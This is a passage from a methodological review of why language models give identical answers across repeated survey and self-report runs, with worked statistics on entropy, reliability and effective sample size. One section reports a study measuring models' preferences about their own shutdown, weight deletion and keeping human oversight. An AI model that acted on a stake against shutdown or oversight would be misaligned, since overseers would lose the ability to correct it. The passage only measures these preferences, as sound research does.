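If training causes the repetition, different training should be able to remove it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by further training four instruction-tuned models, each with roughly two to four billion parameters, to imitate people's answers to the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to answer as a member of it.

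Their measure is based on the probability that two independent answers to the same question agree, which they call a collision. The collision ratio compares this probability for the model and for people:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{people}}}$$

If people split evenly between two options, two people picked at random agree half the time, so $C$ is 0.5. A model that always picks the same option has a $C$ of 1, so its collision ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more.

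Before the extra training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples (each one person's answer to one question), every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.2 before falling again.

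A model with a ratio of 1 varies as much as people do but could still favour different options, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the human one. The median share fell from 32–76% before the extra training to 6–11% after training on all the data.

These results are evidence against the idea that chat models can give only one answer, and they show that the spread of a model's answers depends on what its developers train it to imitate. But the models were playing members of a group. We can't use the experiment to judge how much a model's self-ratings ought to vary, because a model describing itself has no group's range of opinions to reproduce.

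### Raising the temperature

When training has concentrated a model's distribution of answers strongly enough, changing the sampling settings does little to spread it out. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) gave 60 sentences about people's abilities to Llama 3.3 70B. Half contained "even" and half contained "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor cook, and "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. The model rated each person's ability, not its own, from 1 to 5.

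Brousse and Radpour used four layouts of the rating scale and repeated each prompt 20 times at temperature 1.0, which gave 4,800 ratings. All 2,400 of the model's ratings of "only" sentences were 5. The 108 human participants' ratings of these sentences varied and averaged 4.31. In a follow-up with some of the sentences, the model's ratings remained highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

A wide gap in scores would explain this stability. But the experiment had no base model for comparison, so it doesn't show that instruction tuning created the gap. A rating of 5 may also reflect how the model read the sentence. The model still gave the highest ability rating when the researchers reversed the scale's labels, so it was not just choosing the same position on the page.

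### Earlier results from opinion surveys

Researchers noticed this kind of concentration soon after developers began training models on human feedback. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 1,498 questions from US opinion polls. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even on contentious subjects. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups.

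Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, got more mixed results. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey on topics like sex, health insurance and employment, and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models' averaged answers were almost evenly spread across the options. The tuned models' answers varied more in entropy from question to question, but generally still had higher entropy than the census answers.

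However, averaging over option orders can hide repetition. A model that always picks option A on a two-option question has zero entropy for either order. But each answer appears as option A in half of the orders, so the averaged distribution is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. A model can therefore have high entropy after averaging and still give thirty identical answers to one fixed prompt.

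The base models in this study are a bigger problem for the training view. Before the averaging, many of the smaller ones strongly favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". They had received no instruction tuning, so something other than tuning must cause some of the repetition. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models favoured "A" about as strongly as base models did.

### Whether a trained preference is still a preference

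Someone who believes that models have preferences can accept that training produced the identical answers, and reply that training is also the only source of a model's preferences. If a preference could not come from training, no model could have one, however it behaved.

Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" for convenience, but attribute the opinions to the people involved in designing the models. That may be a reasonable way to describe text-davinci-003's approval of a politician, but people also get opinions from others and still hold them as their own.

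The reply is correct, but the training view can hold even if the model has a preference, because it needs to claim only that identical answers are poor evidence of one. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives no information about a room's temperature, even if the room happens to be at 20°C. Likewise, if tuning makes models repeat random numbers and wrong answers to test questions, the same process could make a model repeat a risk rating, even if it does have a preference about risk.

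What the training rewarded also matters. If human raters liked replies in which the assistant described itself as careful, training would make low ratings on the bungee item more likely without necessarily changing any of the model's decisions. Contreras gives this kind of explanation for self-reports that barely match behaviour. If the training instead rewarded the model for avoiding risky actions, it could have given the model a preference for caution. Either kind of training could produce thirty identical ratings.

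Ansari's results offer a simple test of whether a model's answer reflects a preference or a habit. If Gemma 3 4B preferred 17 to other numbers, it should still favour 17 when the range shrinks from 1–30 to 1–20, since 17 is still available and the model almost never chose the numbers that were removed. But on the shorter range, 17 was the most likely number in only two of the 33 tests of tuned models, and neither involved Gemma.

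## The view that repetition depends on the question, the model and the set-up

On a third view, how often a model repeats an answer depends on the question, the model, the prompt and the temperature, and whether researchers call the answers "identical" depends on their measure. The two explanations so far both assume that models repeat themselves, which this view considers too broad. For example, Gemma's tendency to answer 17 depended on the range it was given, and results like this make it hard to generalize about how chat models answer.

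### Repetition in the same model

Some of the clearest evidence comes from knowledge questions rather than self-report questions. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each question of a four-option general-knowledge test to open models ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives the share of consistent questions for six of the models:

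| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Mixtral nearly always repeated its answers, while the base Llama model at temperature 1.0 rarely did, so a researcher who tested only one of them would draw the wrong conclusion about language models in general. The tuned Llama-3-8B at temperature 1.0 is the most useful case because only the question changed. With the same weights, prompt format and temperature throughout, it was consistent on half of the questions and inconsistent on the other half.

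The two Llama-3-8B rows also support the training view, since tuning raised the share of questions answered consistently at every temperature. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because that share varies almost as much among tuned models of different sizes and generations.

Defenders of the other views could reply that the exceptions are mostly small, old models. The larger models in the table repeated themselves far more, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that agreement between runs rose with almost every new generation of OpenAI models. If that trend holds for self-report questions, the third view will become less true over time. It therefore needs evidence that recent models vary when they describe themselves.

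### Twenty-five models and 300 items

The 30-run study by Contreras appears to provide it. He tested 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. He ran the questionnaire in March 2026 at temperature 1.0, with a new conversation for every item. For most items, the model rates how far it agrees with a statement about its own behaviour, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

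He also worded the items to avoid uniform answers. He left out words like "always" and "never", because models tend to give the same reply to absolute statements. He avoided asking models to admit to doing something "unnecessarily", because they uniformly disagree. If these rules work, an author can raise or lower the repeat rate through wording alone, as the third view would predict.

Before collecting any data, Contreras registered a rule to exclude any model that refused more than 40% of the items or showed no variance on more than 60% of them. No model met either condition. He also makes the much stronger claim that no item had zero variance within any model.

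Taken literally, this means that in all 7,500 combinations of item and model, at least one of the 30 answers differed from the rest. That would be surprising. If every model gives its favourite answer with probability *p*, the expected number of combinations with 30 identical answers is:

$$7500 \times p^{30}$$

If *p* were 90% for every combination, about 318 combinations would show no variance. For at least a 50% chance of finding none, *p* would have to be about 73% or lower. Models that concentrated their answers as strongly as the models in most of the studies so far could not have produced this result.

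### What the appendices show

The paper's own figures contradict the literal claim. Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items that models tend to answer in similar ways, to form five scales from 100 of the items. He named them Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. Deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement. Each model gave 780 answers to its 26 items, and he scored each answer so that 1 is the least deferential.

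The lowest average on this scale was 1.01, and the standardised scores in another appendix show that it belonged to Mistral Large 3. Even if the unrounded average was just under 1.015, the model's 780 answers add up to at most 11 points more than if every answer had scored 1. So answers can have varied on at most 11 of the 26 items, and at least 15 items must have received the same answer all 30 times.

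A table of reliability figures suggests there are more cases. For each model and scale, it gives Cronbach's alpha, which here measures whether the answers to different items rise and fall together from run to run. Each item had its own conversation, so there is no reason to expect this, and most of the values are close to zero. But three of the 125 are exactly 1.00: Claude Opus 4.6 on Boldness and Verbosity, and Gemma 3 27B on Boldness.

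The most likely explanation is that none of these answers changed. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and software often fills in a default value when that happens. The averages fit this explanation. Ten unchanging whole-number answers always average to an exact multiple of 0.1, and the standardised scores for the ten Boldness items convert back to averages of about 2.6 for Opus 4.6 and 3.5 for Gemma. If this is right, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 30 times to each of the 29 items in those two scales.

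The other 122 values are evidence that answers varied, because alpha is undefined when nothing varies. Unless the software handled such cases differently, at least one item must have varied in each of these combinations of model and scale. Contreras interprets the values near zero as a sign of "high determinism", but independent answers produce an alpha near zero however widely they vary.

He gives no standard deviations for single items, so the size of the variation is uncertain. A limit comes from his comparison of the first 15 runs with the last 15. Across the 25 models, the two sets of Responsiveness scores correlated at .991. The scale has 29 items, so each score is an average of 435 answers, and the standard deviation between models was 0.66 points. If the answers are independent, their average variance can be at most about:

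$$(1 - 0.991) \times 0.66^2 \times 435 \approx 1.7$$

That is a standard deviation of 1.3 points, close to the 1.41 of a model that picks all five answers equally often, so the limit is very loose. As with the DOSPERT totals, a nearly constant scale score is compatible with individual answers that vary a lot or hardly at all.

The finding that no model exceeded the 60% limit could still be correct, but it relies on a count of zero-variance items, and the published count is wrong. The raw answers are public, so anyone can recount the items. Until someone does, the study supports a moderate version of the third view, which is that recent models give the same answer every time to some self-report items and vary on others.

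### Self-reports compared with human ratings

Varied answers are not necessarily more informative than identical ones. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, such as how a crocodile differs from an alligator, and 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits. Across the 25 models, the mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18).

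The human ratings were imperfect but not meaningless. Three language models that rated the replies agreed with the human raters at .51 on average. Guardedness, a tendency to refuse or hold back, had the most reliable human ratings, yet those ratings correlated at −.14 with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

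Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, though its interval also included zero. Correcting for unreliable measurement raises this to .71, while the other four correlations stay between −.18 and .26. But models that called themselves verbose wrote hardly more words than the others (a correlation of .12). The results for single traits are imprecise because there were only 25 models, some from the same developer.

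The scale scores were very stable, with correlations of at least .965 between the two halves of the runs. Thirty runs therefore gave a precise average of each model's self-reports, but for four of the five traits that average did little to predict how people perceived the model's behavior.

### How much repetition is too much

A repeat rate also means little without something to compare it with. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) study synthetic respondents, which are models that answer a survey as if they were a particular person. One of their eleven tests repeats a question and compares how often the synthetic respondents and real people give the same answer again. It counts as an error if the synthetic respondents repeat their answers either more or less often than people do.

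Chidichimo and colleagues studied nine models and twenty sources of human data, and conclude that models often answer too consistently. A model can be too consistent without always giving the same answer. If 70% of people repeat their answer to a question, a model that repeats its answer 85% of the time is too consistent, but it still gives a different answer in about one run in seven.

The choice of measure matters here too. Besides exact agreement, the test uses Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

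$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose 95% of respondents answer "yes" on each of two occasions. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still agree 90.5% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 92% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.16, although 92% sounds like strong repetition. If every synthetic respondent always answers "yes", exact agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%.

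As in the experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, the models were role-playing as people, so the results don't show how much a model's description of itself should vary.

### Models that return the same probabilities

Decision models, a new kind of model, repeat their answers by design. They return a probability for each point on a rating scale and write no text. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested fourteen of them on a 68-item Lithuanian workplace survey. Each model received the profiles of 100 real employees and answered the survey as each of them. The interface has no temperature or seed to set, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe most of the models as deterministic.

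This kind of repetition doesn't mean that a model favours one answer. Suppose a decision model returns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the ratings 1 to 5, and returns them every time. A researcher who rounds the expected score will record a 3 in every run. A researcher who instead draws a rating at random from those probabilities in each run will get a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and two ratings will match only 26% of the time. The model's output is the same in both cases, so the repeated 3s come from the rounding.

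Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared these methods and found that, averaged over the employees, the full probabilities came much closer to the spread of real answers than the rounded ratings did. Rounding had removed variety from the models' output. Recording only the most likely answer could do the same with any chat model.

### Why variance can miss concentration

Even when answers vary, the measure affects how much variety researchers see. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item questionnaire about whether people look for the best option or settle for a good one. Without a persona, the model chose only 1, 3 or 5 on the five-point scale, and 60% of its answers were 3.

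The variance of these answers was about the same as that of people's answers. A simple example shows how this can happen:

| Share of answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories used | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 1.6 | 1.37 |
| All five used | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 1.6 | 2.27 |

The first set of answers covers fewer categories, but more of the answers are at the ends of the scale, where each one adds more to the variance. Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between answers, so it reflects the missing categories. In the experiment, mean entropy was 1.24 bits for the model without a persona and 2.20 bits for people, out of a maximum of 2.32.

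When Lee and Wang also gave the model a real person's answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire, entropy rose to 2.01 bits. Raising the temperature never produced a comparable improvement, and it made the simulated correlations between questionnaires less accurate. For Llama 3.1 70B, their average error rose from 0.25 at temperature 0.8 to 0.36 at 1.2.

The three entropy figures measure different kinds of spread. The figure for people describes differences between people, and the 2.01 bits describe differences between personas. The entropy could be 2.01 bits even if no persona ever changed its answer. The comparison shows that the prompt can make a model use more of the scale, but not that a model given one fixed persona would vary from run to run.

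The 1.24 bits are more relevant to the third view. They are equivalent to choosing among about 2.4 equally likely answers, so without a persona this model favored a few answers but did not always give the same one. The evidence covers only one model and six items.

### Medians mistaken for repeated runs

The zero standard deviations in *Artificial Finance* were calculated across the medians of seven models, so they aren't evidence that each model gave the same answer 100 times.

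Suppose one model prices a lottery at $60 in 51 runs and $40 in the other 49. Its answers have a median of $60 and a standard deviation of $10. If the other six models also have a median of $60, the table will show a zero.

A large standard deviation across models also doesn't show that any model changed its answer between runs. One of the lottery questions has a standard deviation of 30.6, but the published minimum, average and maximum imply that six models had a median of 91 and the seventh had a median of 10. Each model could have given the same answer in every run.

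*Artificial Finance* correctly reports that the medians were identical, but suggests that the models may have followed deterministic strategies or been unable to represent uncertainty across repeated trials. The table can't support either suggestion. A simpler explanation for the matching medians is that the models mostly priced lotteries at their average payout, and the same calculation gives the same price.

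### How the studies differ

The studies that seem to disagree about repetition differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Models | Questions | Temperature | Runs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 25, available in early 2026 | Self-report | 1.0 | 30 | Whether an item's answers vary at all | Some items never vary, others do |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2025 version) | 50, up to January 2025 | Self-rating of risk, 0 to 10 | Default, typically 0.3 to 0.7 for open models | 100 | Standard deviation for each model | 11 of 50 models never vary |
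| Mikaelson and colleagues | 4 frontier models, 2026 | Lottery choices | 1.0 | 50 | Standard deviation of the certainty equivalent | 0.002 to 0.312 units |
| Brousse and Radpour | Llama 3.3 70B | Ratings of other people's ability | 1.0 | 20 | Ratings from 1 to 5 | All 2,400 ratings of "only" sentences are 5 |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | 6 open models in the table above | General knowledge | 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 | 10 | Same answer at least 9 times | 11% to 99% of questions |
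| Lee and Wang | Llama 3.1 70B | Self-report, with and without a persona | 0.8 | 40 personas | Entropy | 1.24 bits without a persona, 2.01 with |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | 14 decision models | Workplace survey, answered as an employee | None to set | 1 per profile, plus repeated requests as a check | Probability of each rating | Mostly deterministic |
| *Artificial Finance* | 7 | Financial choices | 0.7 | 100 | Standard deviation of the models' medians | Zero for 5 of 14 questions, but not a measure of repetition |

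Temperature explains part of the conflict, as Pinhanez and colleagues show for small models. It can't explain all of it, because three of the studies used a temperature of 1.0 and got different results.

The same item could appear as evidence of repetition in one study and of variation in another, depending on the number of runs and the cut-off. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer with a probability of 90%. It has a 74% chance of giving that answer in at least nine of ten runs, which Pinhanez and colleagues would count as consistent. It has only a 4% chance of giving it 30 times in a row and almost no chance of giving it 100 times in a row. The 11 models in Ouyang and colleagues' data that never varied in 100 runs are therefore much stronger evidence of repetition than a model that passes the nine-out-of-ten test.

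Repetition also depends on the kind of question. The best evidence comes from the data of Ouyang and colleagues, in which the same models, over the same number of runs, repeated their answers more often when classifying their attitude to risk than when dividing money between shares and bonds. The number of possible answers may partly explain the gap, since the first question had three and the second had eleven.

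## What averaging repeated answers can and cannot estimate

Psychologists average repeated answers because people's answers vary for reasons unrelated to what a question measures. In the American survey used in *Same Person, Different Advice*, 3,712 people chose one of four levels of financial risk twice, two years apart. The second time, 41% chose a different level, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels. But the average level only rose from 1.72 to 1.83, so many of the individual changes cancelled out.

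Repeating the question can do the same for one person. If each answer is a fixed attitude plus an independent random error, the errors partly cancel in the average. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people. If one answer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* answers has reliability:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The American survey's correlation of 0.47 is an estimate of *r*. Averaging five answers per person would raise the reliability to 0.82, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.90. Because some of the changes were real, 0.47 probably understates how reliable one answer is.

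Averaging repeated answers also cancels out a chat model's random variation, but that variation may be only a small part of the error. In the same study, seven recent models acted as financial advisers and recommended how much of a client's savings to put into stocks. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, the recommended share moved by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they changed only the client's answer to the risk question, it moved by 10.5 to 16.3 points. Averaging repeated runs would have removed only the variation between identical prompts. These were recommendations rather than self-reports, but averaging has the same limit for a questionnaire item whose answer depends on its wording.

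### The variance of an average

Suppose a researcher wants a model's average answer to the bungee item over all reasonable wordings. They pick *m* wordings at random and send each one *n* times. The answer in run *r* of wording *j* is:

$$y_{jr} = \mu + b_j + e_{jr}$$

$\mu$ is the average the researcher wants to estimate, $b_j$ is the amount by which wording *j* shifts the answer, and $e_{jr}$ is the random variation in run *r* of that wording. The variance of $b_j$ is the between-prompt variance, *B*, and the variance of $e_{jr}$ is the within-prompt variance, *W*.

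Averaging *n* runs of one wording divides *W* by *n*. It doesn't reduce the shift $b_j$, because every run of that wording has the same shift. The average for one wording therefore has a variance of $B + W/n$. Averaging over *m* independent wordings divides all of this by *m*:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mn}$$

The number of runs appears only in the second term, so extra runs can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wordings.

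For example, let *B* be 0.5 and *W* be 0.02, so that answers differ much more between wordings than between runs. With a budget of 100 calls, the researcher could divide them in these ways:

| Design | True standard error | Standard error if all 100 answers count as independent | Number of independent answers it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.71 | 0.014 | 1.04 |
| 20 wordings, 5 runs each | 0.16 | 0.07 | 20.6 |
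| 100 wordings, 1 run each | 0.07 | 0.07 | 100 |

With a single wording, the textbook formula makes the average look 50 times more precise than it is. Its 95% confidence interval would extend only 0.03 points on either side of the average. If the wording shifts follow a normal distribution, that interval would contain $\mu$ about 3% of the time.

The 0.014 is the uncertainty in the model's average answer to one exact prompt, which 100 runs measure very precisely. A company that will only ever use that prompt may want to know this average. But it is a mistake to report 0.014 as the uncertainty about the model's attitude to risk.

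Adding more items doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompt if all the items share the same instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows this with simulations. As a researcher adds items, the usual confidence interval narrows around an estimate that still contains this error, so the interval misses the true value more often.

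### Effective sample size

The last column of the table gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would produce the same standard error. An independent answer here means one run of a freshly chosen wording. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the design effect gives the factor by which to divide the number of runs:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

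In the example, $\rho$ is 0.5/0.52, or 0.96. The design effect for 100 runs of one wording is 96.2, so those runs are equivalent to 100/96.2 = 1.04 independent answers. If the model gave the same answer on every run of a wording, $\rho$ would be 1, and any number of runs would be equivalent to one answer.

Didenko and colleagues calculated effective sample sizes for 20 models that chose between two courses of action in 225 everyday scenarios. They ran each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, which gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers per model. Six models never changed an answer. The effective sample sizes were between 214 and 296, about one observation per scenario, so they analysed the scenarios rather than the runs. They estimate that treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small for a model with 30 runs per scenario.

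Temperature 0 makes repeated answers likely, but the effective sample size can also be low at higher temperatures. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs, pass or fail, on about 80% of the problems. Confidence intervals that treated each model's 495 runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For estimating performance on these 99 problems alone, they were about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted differences in difficulty between problems as random variation between runs.

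Zhou and colleagues also calculated the most that repetition could ever achieve. Going from one run per problem to infinitely many reduces the variance of the average score by a factor of:

$$1 + \frac{W}{B}$$

For these programming tests, *B* is the variance between problems. The median factor was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. In the bungee example, the factor is 1.04, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 2%.

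Repeated runs are still necessary for estimating *W*. Collecting one answer for each of 100 wordings gives the smallest standard error, but a researcher can't then tell how much of the spread comes from the wordings and how much from random draws. With 100 answers to one wording, a researcher can estimate *W* but not *B*. Estimating both takes at least two wordings and at least two runs of some of them.

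### An estimate for model preferences

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) makes this kind of estimate for models' preferences about their own situation. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing conversation. He used five question formats and repeated everything five times at temperature 1.0. One format asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict that choice. Two more offered points at a rising cost, described in numbers in one and in words in the other. The fifth asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

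Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers five. Hung wanted to know how reliably the study measured each model's profile, meaning the pattern of its preferences across the 15 outcomes. With *f* formats and *n* runs, the reliability of the profile is:

$$G = \frac{V_{\text{profile}}}{V_{\text{profile}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{format}}}{f} + \dfrac{V_{\text{run}}}{fn}}$$

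The variance that belonged to a model's profile in every format was 0.028. The variance in the profile that depended on the format was 0.196, seven times as large, and the variance between runs was 0.328. These give the following reliabilities:

| Formats | Runs | Reliability of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 (the study as run) | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.42 |
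| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 38 | 5 | 0.80 |

In this study, the variance between runs was the largest of the three. Adding more runs still helped little, because averaging over five runs in each of five formats had already divided that variance by 25, but had divided the format variance only by five. If the answers were nearly deterministic, more runs would help even less.

Reliability differed widely between outcomes, which the averages don't show. The measure of whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight had a reliability of 0.89, the only one above 0.80. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, Hung could not separate any stable difference between models from noise.

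The projections for larger numbers of formats are rough. The formula treats the formats as independent, but the results for choosing between outcomes and for predicting that choice correlated at 0.99, and the two formats with rising costs correlated at 0.86. The five formats were therefore closer to three independent ones, and adding close copies of them would help less than the table indicates. The formats also differ from one another more than two wordings of the bungee item do, so the format variance is probably a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary rewording.

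Didenko and colleagues cite an older calculation by Dmitrij Żatuchin that also found little benefit from repetition. That calculation is no longer usable as evidence because Żatuchin withdrew it in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), explaining that it extrapolated beyond the three prompts he had tested and gave no margin of error.

### What identical runs leave open

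Even for one exact prompt, identical answers don't show that the model can give only one answer. A model that answers "3" 98% of the time has about a 55% chance of giving thirty 3s in a row.

Let *q* be the combined probability of all the other answers. The chance that none of them appears in *n* runs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *q*:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

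| Identical runs | Highest probability of other answers (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After thirty 3s, the textbook standard error is zero, but the model's expected score for this prompt might not be 3. If the remaining 9.5% of the probability were all on "4", the expected score would be 3.10 and the standard deviation 0.29. If it were all on "7", the expected score would be 3.38 and the standard deviation 1.17. The identical runs are equally consistent with both cases.

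Combining several items gives a tighter bound on the average. If none of the 30 DOSPERT items varied in 30 runs, there would be 900 answers without an exception, and the average probability of a different answer across items would be at most 0.33%. A single item could still have a much higher probability, because its own bound remains 9.5%.

All these bounds hold only if the runs are independent. If every run used the same seed, thirty identical answers would count as one observation, and the bound would be 95%.

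### Statistics that fail when answers barely vary

Many standard statistics divide by a measure of spread. When the spread is zero they are undefined, and when it is tiny they can be misleading. The t-test, for instance, compares two models by dividing the difference between their averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n + s_2^2/n}}$$

If one model answers "3" thirty times and another answers "4" thirty times, the denominator of *t* is zero. If the second model instead answers "3" once and "4" the other 29 times, *t* is 29, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference by the usual standards.

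The models almost certainly answer this prompt differently. But if each has a between-prompt variance of 0.5, and changes in wording affect them independently, then with only one wording the difference between them has a standard error of about 1. The observed difference of 0.97 is therefore no larger than we would expect from the choice of wording alone. Fisher's exact test avoids the division by zero because it uses counts of answers, but it also compares the models only on this prompt.

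Correlations between items have a similar problem. Suppose a model answers two items in 30 runs, and its answer to each item is the same in every run but one, when it is one point higher. The correlation across runs is 1 if both higher answers occur in the same run and −0.03 if they occur in different runs, so a single run can make the items look perfectly related or unrelated.

A correlation across models can be low even when most answers match. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires in which three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases but correlated at only .55. A correlation depends on how much the models differ from each other, so if most choose the same answer, a few changes can lower the correlation a lot. The models' average scores were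 steadier, correlating at .915 for 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same scale.

Reliability coefficients also depend on how much the things being measured differ. In one common version, reliability is the variance between models divided by the total variance:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{variance between runs}}$$

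In the data from Ouyang and colleagues, nine models rated their willingness to take risks at 7 in every run. The variance between these models and the variance across runs are both zero, so the reliability is undefined. Adding Baichuan2-7B-Chat, which always answered 0, makes the reliability 1.00, the maximum, even though the nine models' answers are no more informative than before.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the problem for models that grade answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality. A reliability coefficient for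 self-reports can likewise rise or fall with the choice of models in the study, even if no model changes how it answers.

More elaborate methods can lose data without warning. In Hung's study, Claude's exchange rate was exactly zero for every item that could be scored, so that format didn't show which outcomes it preferred. Hung also tried fitting a curve to the cost at which each model stopped collecting points. The curve can't be fitted when a model never switches, and using it lost 30% of the data. Leaving out models that never change their answer makes the group look more variable than it is.

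### Unanimous choices between two options

Researchers who want to avoid rating scales often ask a model to choose between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, and they presented each pair in both orders. They used the choices to estimate each outcome's utility, a number that represents how much the model values that outcome.

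Their method assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The fraction inside it is the difference between the two average utilities, divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the utilities themselves.

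A split vote allows an estimate of this distance. If the model chooses *x* in 15 of 20 votes, the best estimate is 0.67, because $\Phi(0.67) = 0.75$. A unanimous vote doesn't, because many distances would make one likely:

| Distance between the options | Probability of choosing *x* once | Probability of choosing *x* 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 84% | 3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 63% |
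| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.9% |

Larger distances between *x* and *y* always fit the data better, so there is no best estimate. Twenty unanimous votes rule out distances below about 1.08 at the 95% level but set no upper limit. The researcher learns that the model ranks *x* above *y*, but can't tell whether it values *x* slightly more or far more.

Adding more options doesn't help estimate the distances between utilities if the model answers each comparison the same way every time. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, predict this pattern almost perfectly, but so do utilities of 100, 5 and 0 with the same standard deviations. This matters for some of the ways Mazeika and colleagues use their results, such as calculating how many lives in one group a model would exchange for a life in another,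 because exchange rates depend on the distances between utilities as well as their order.

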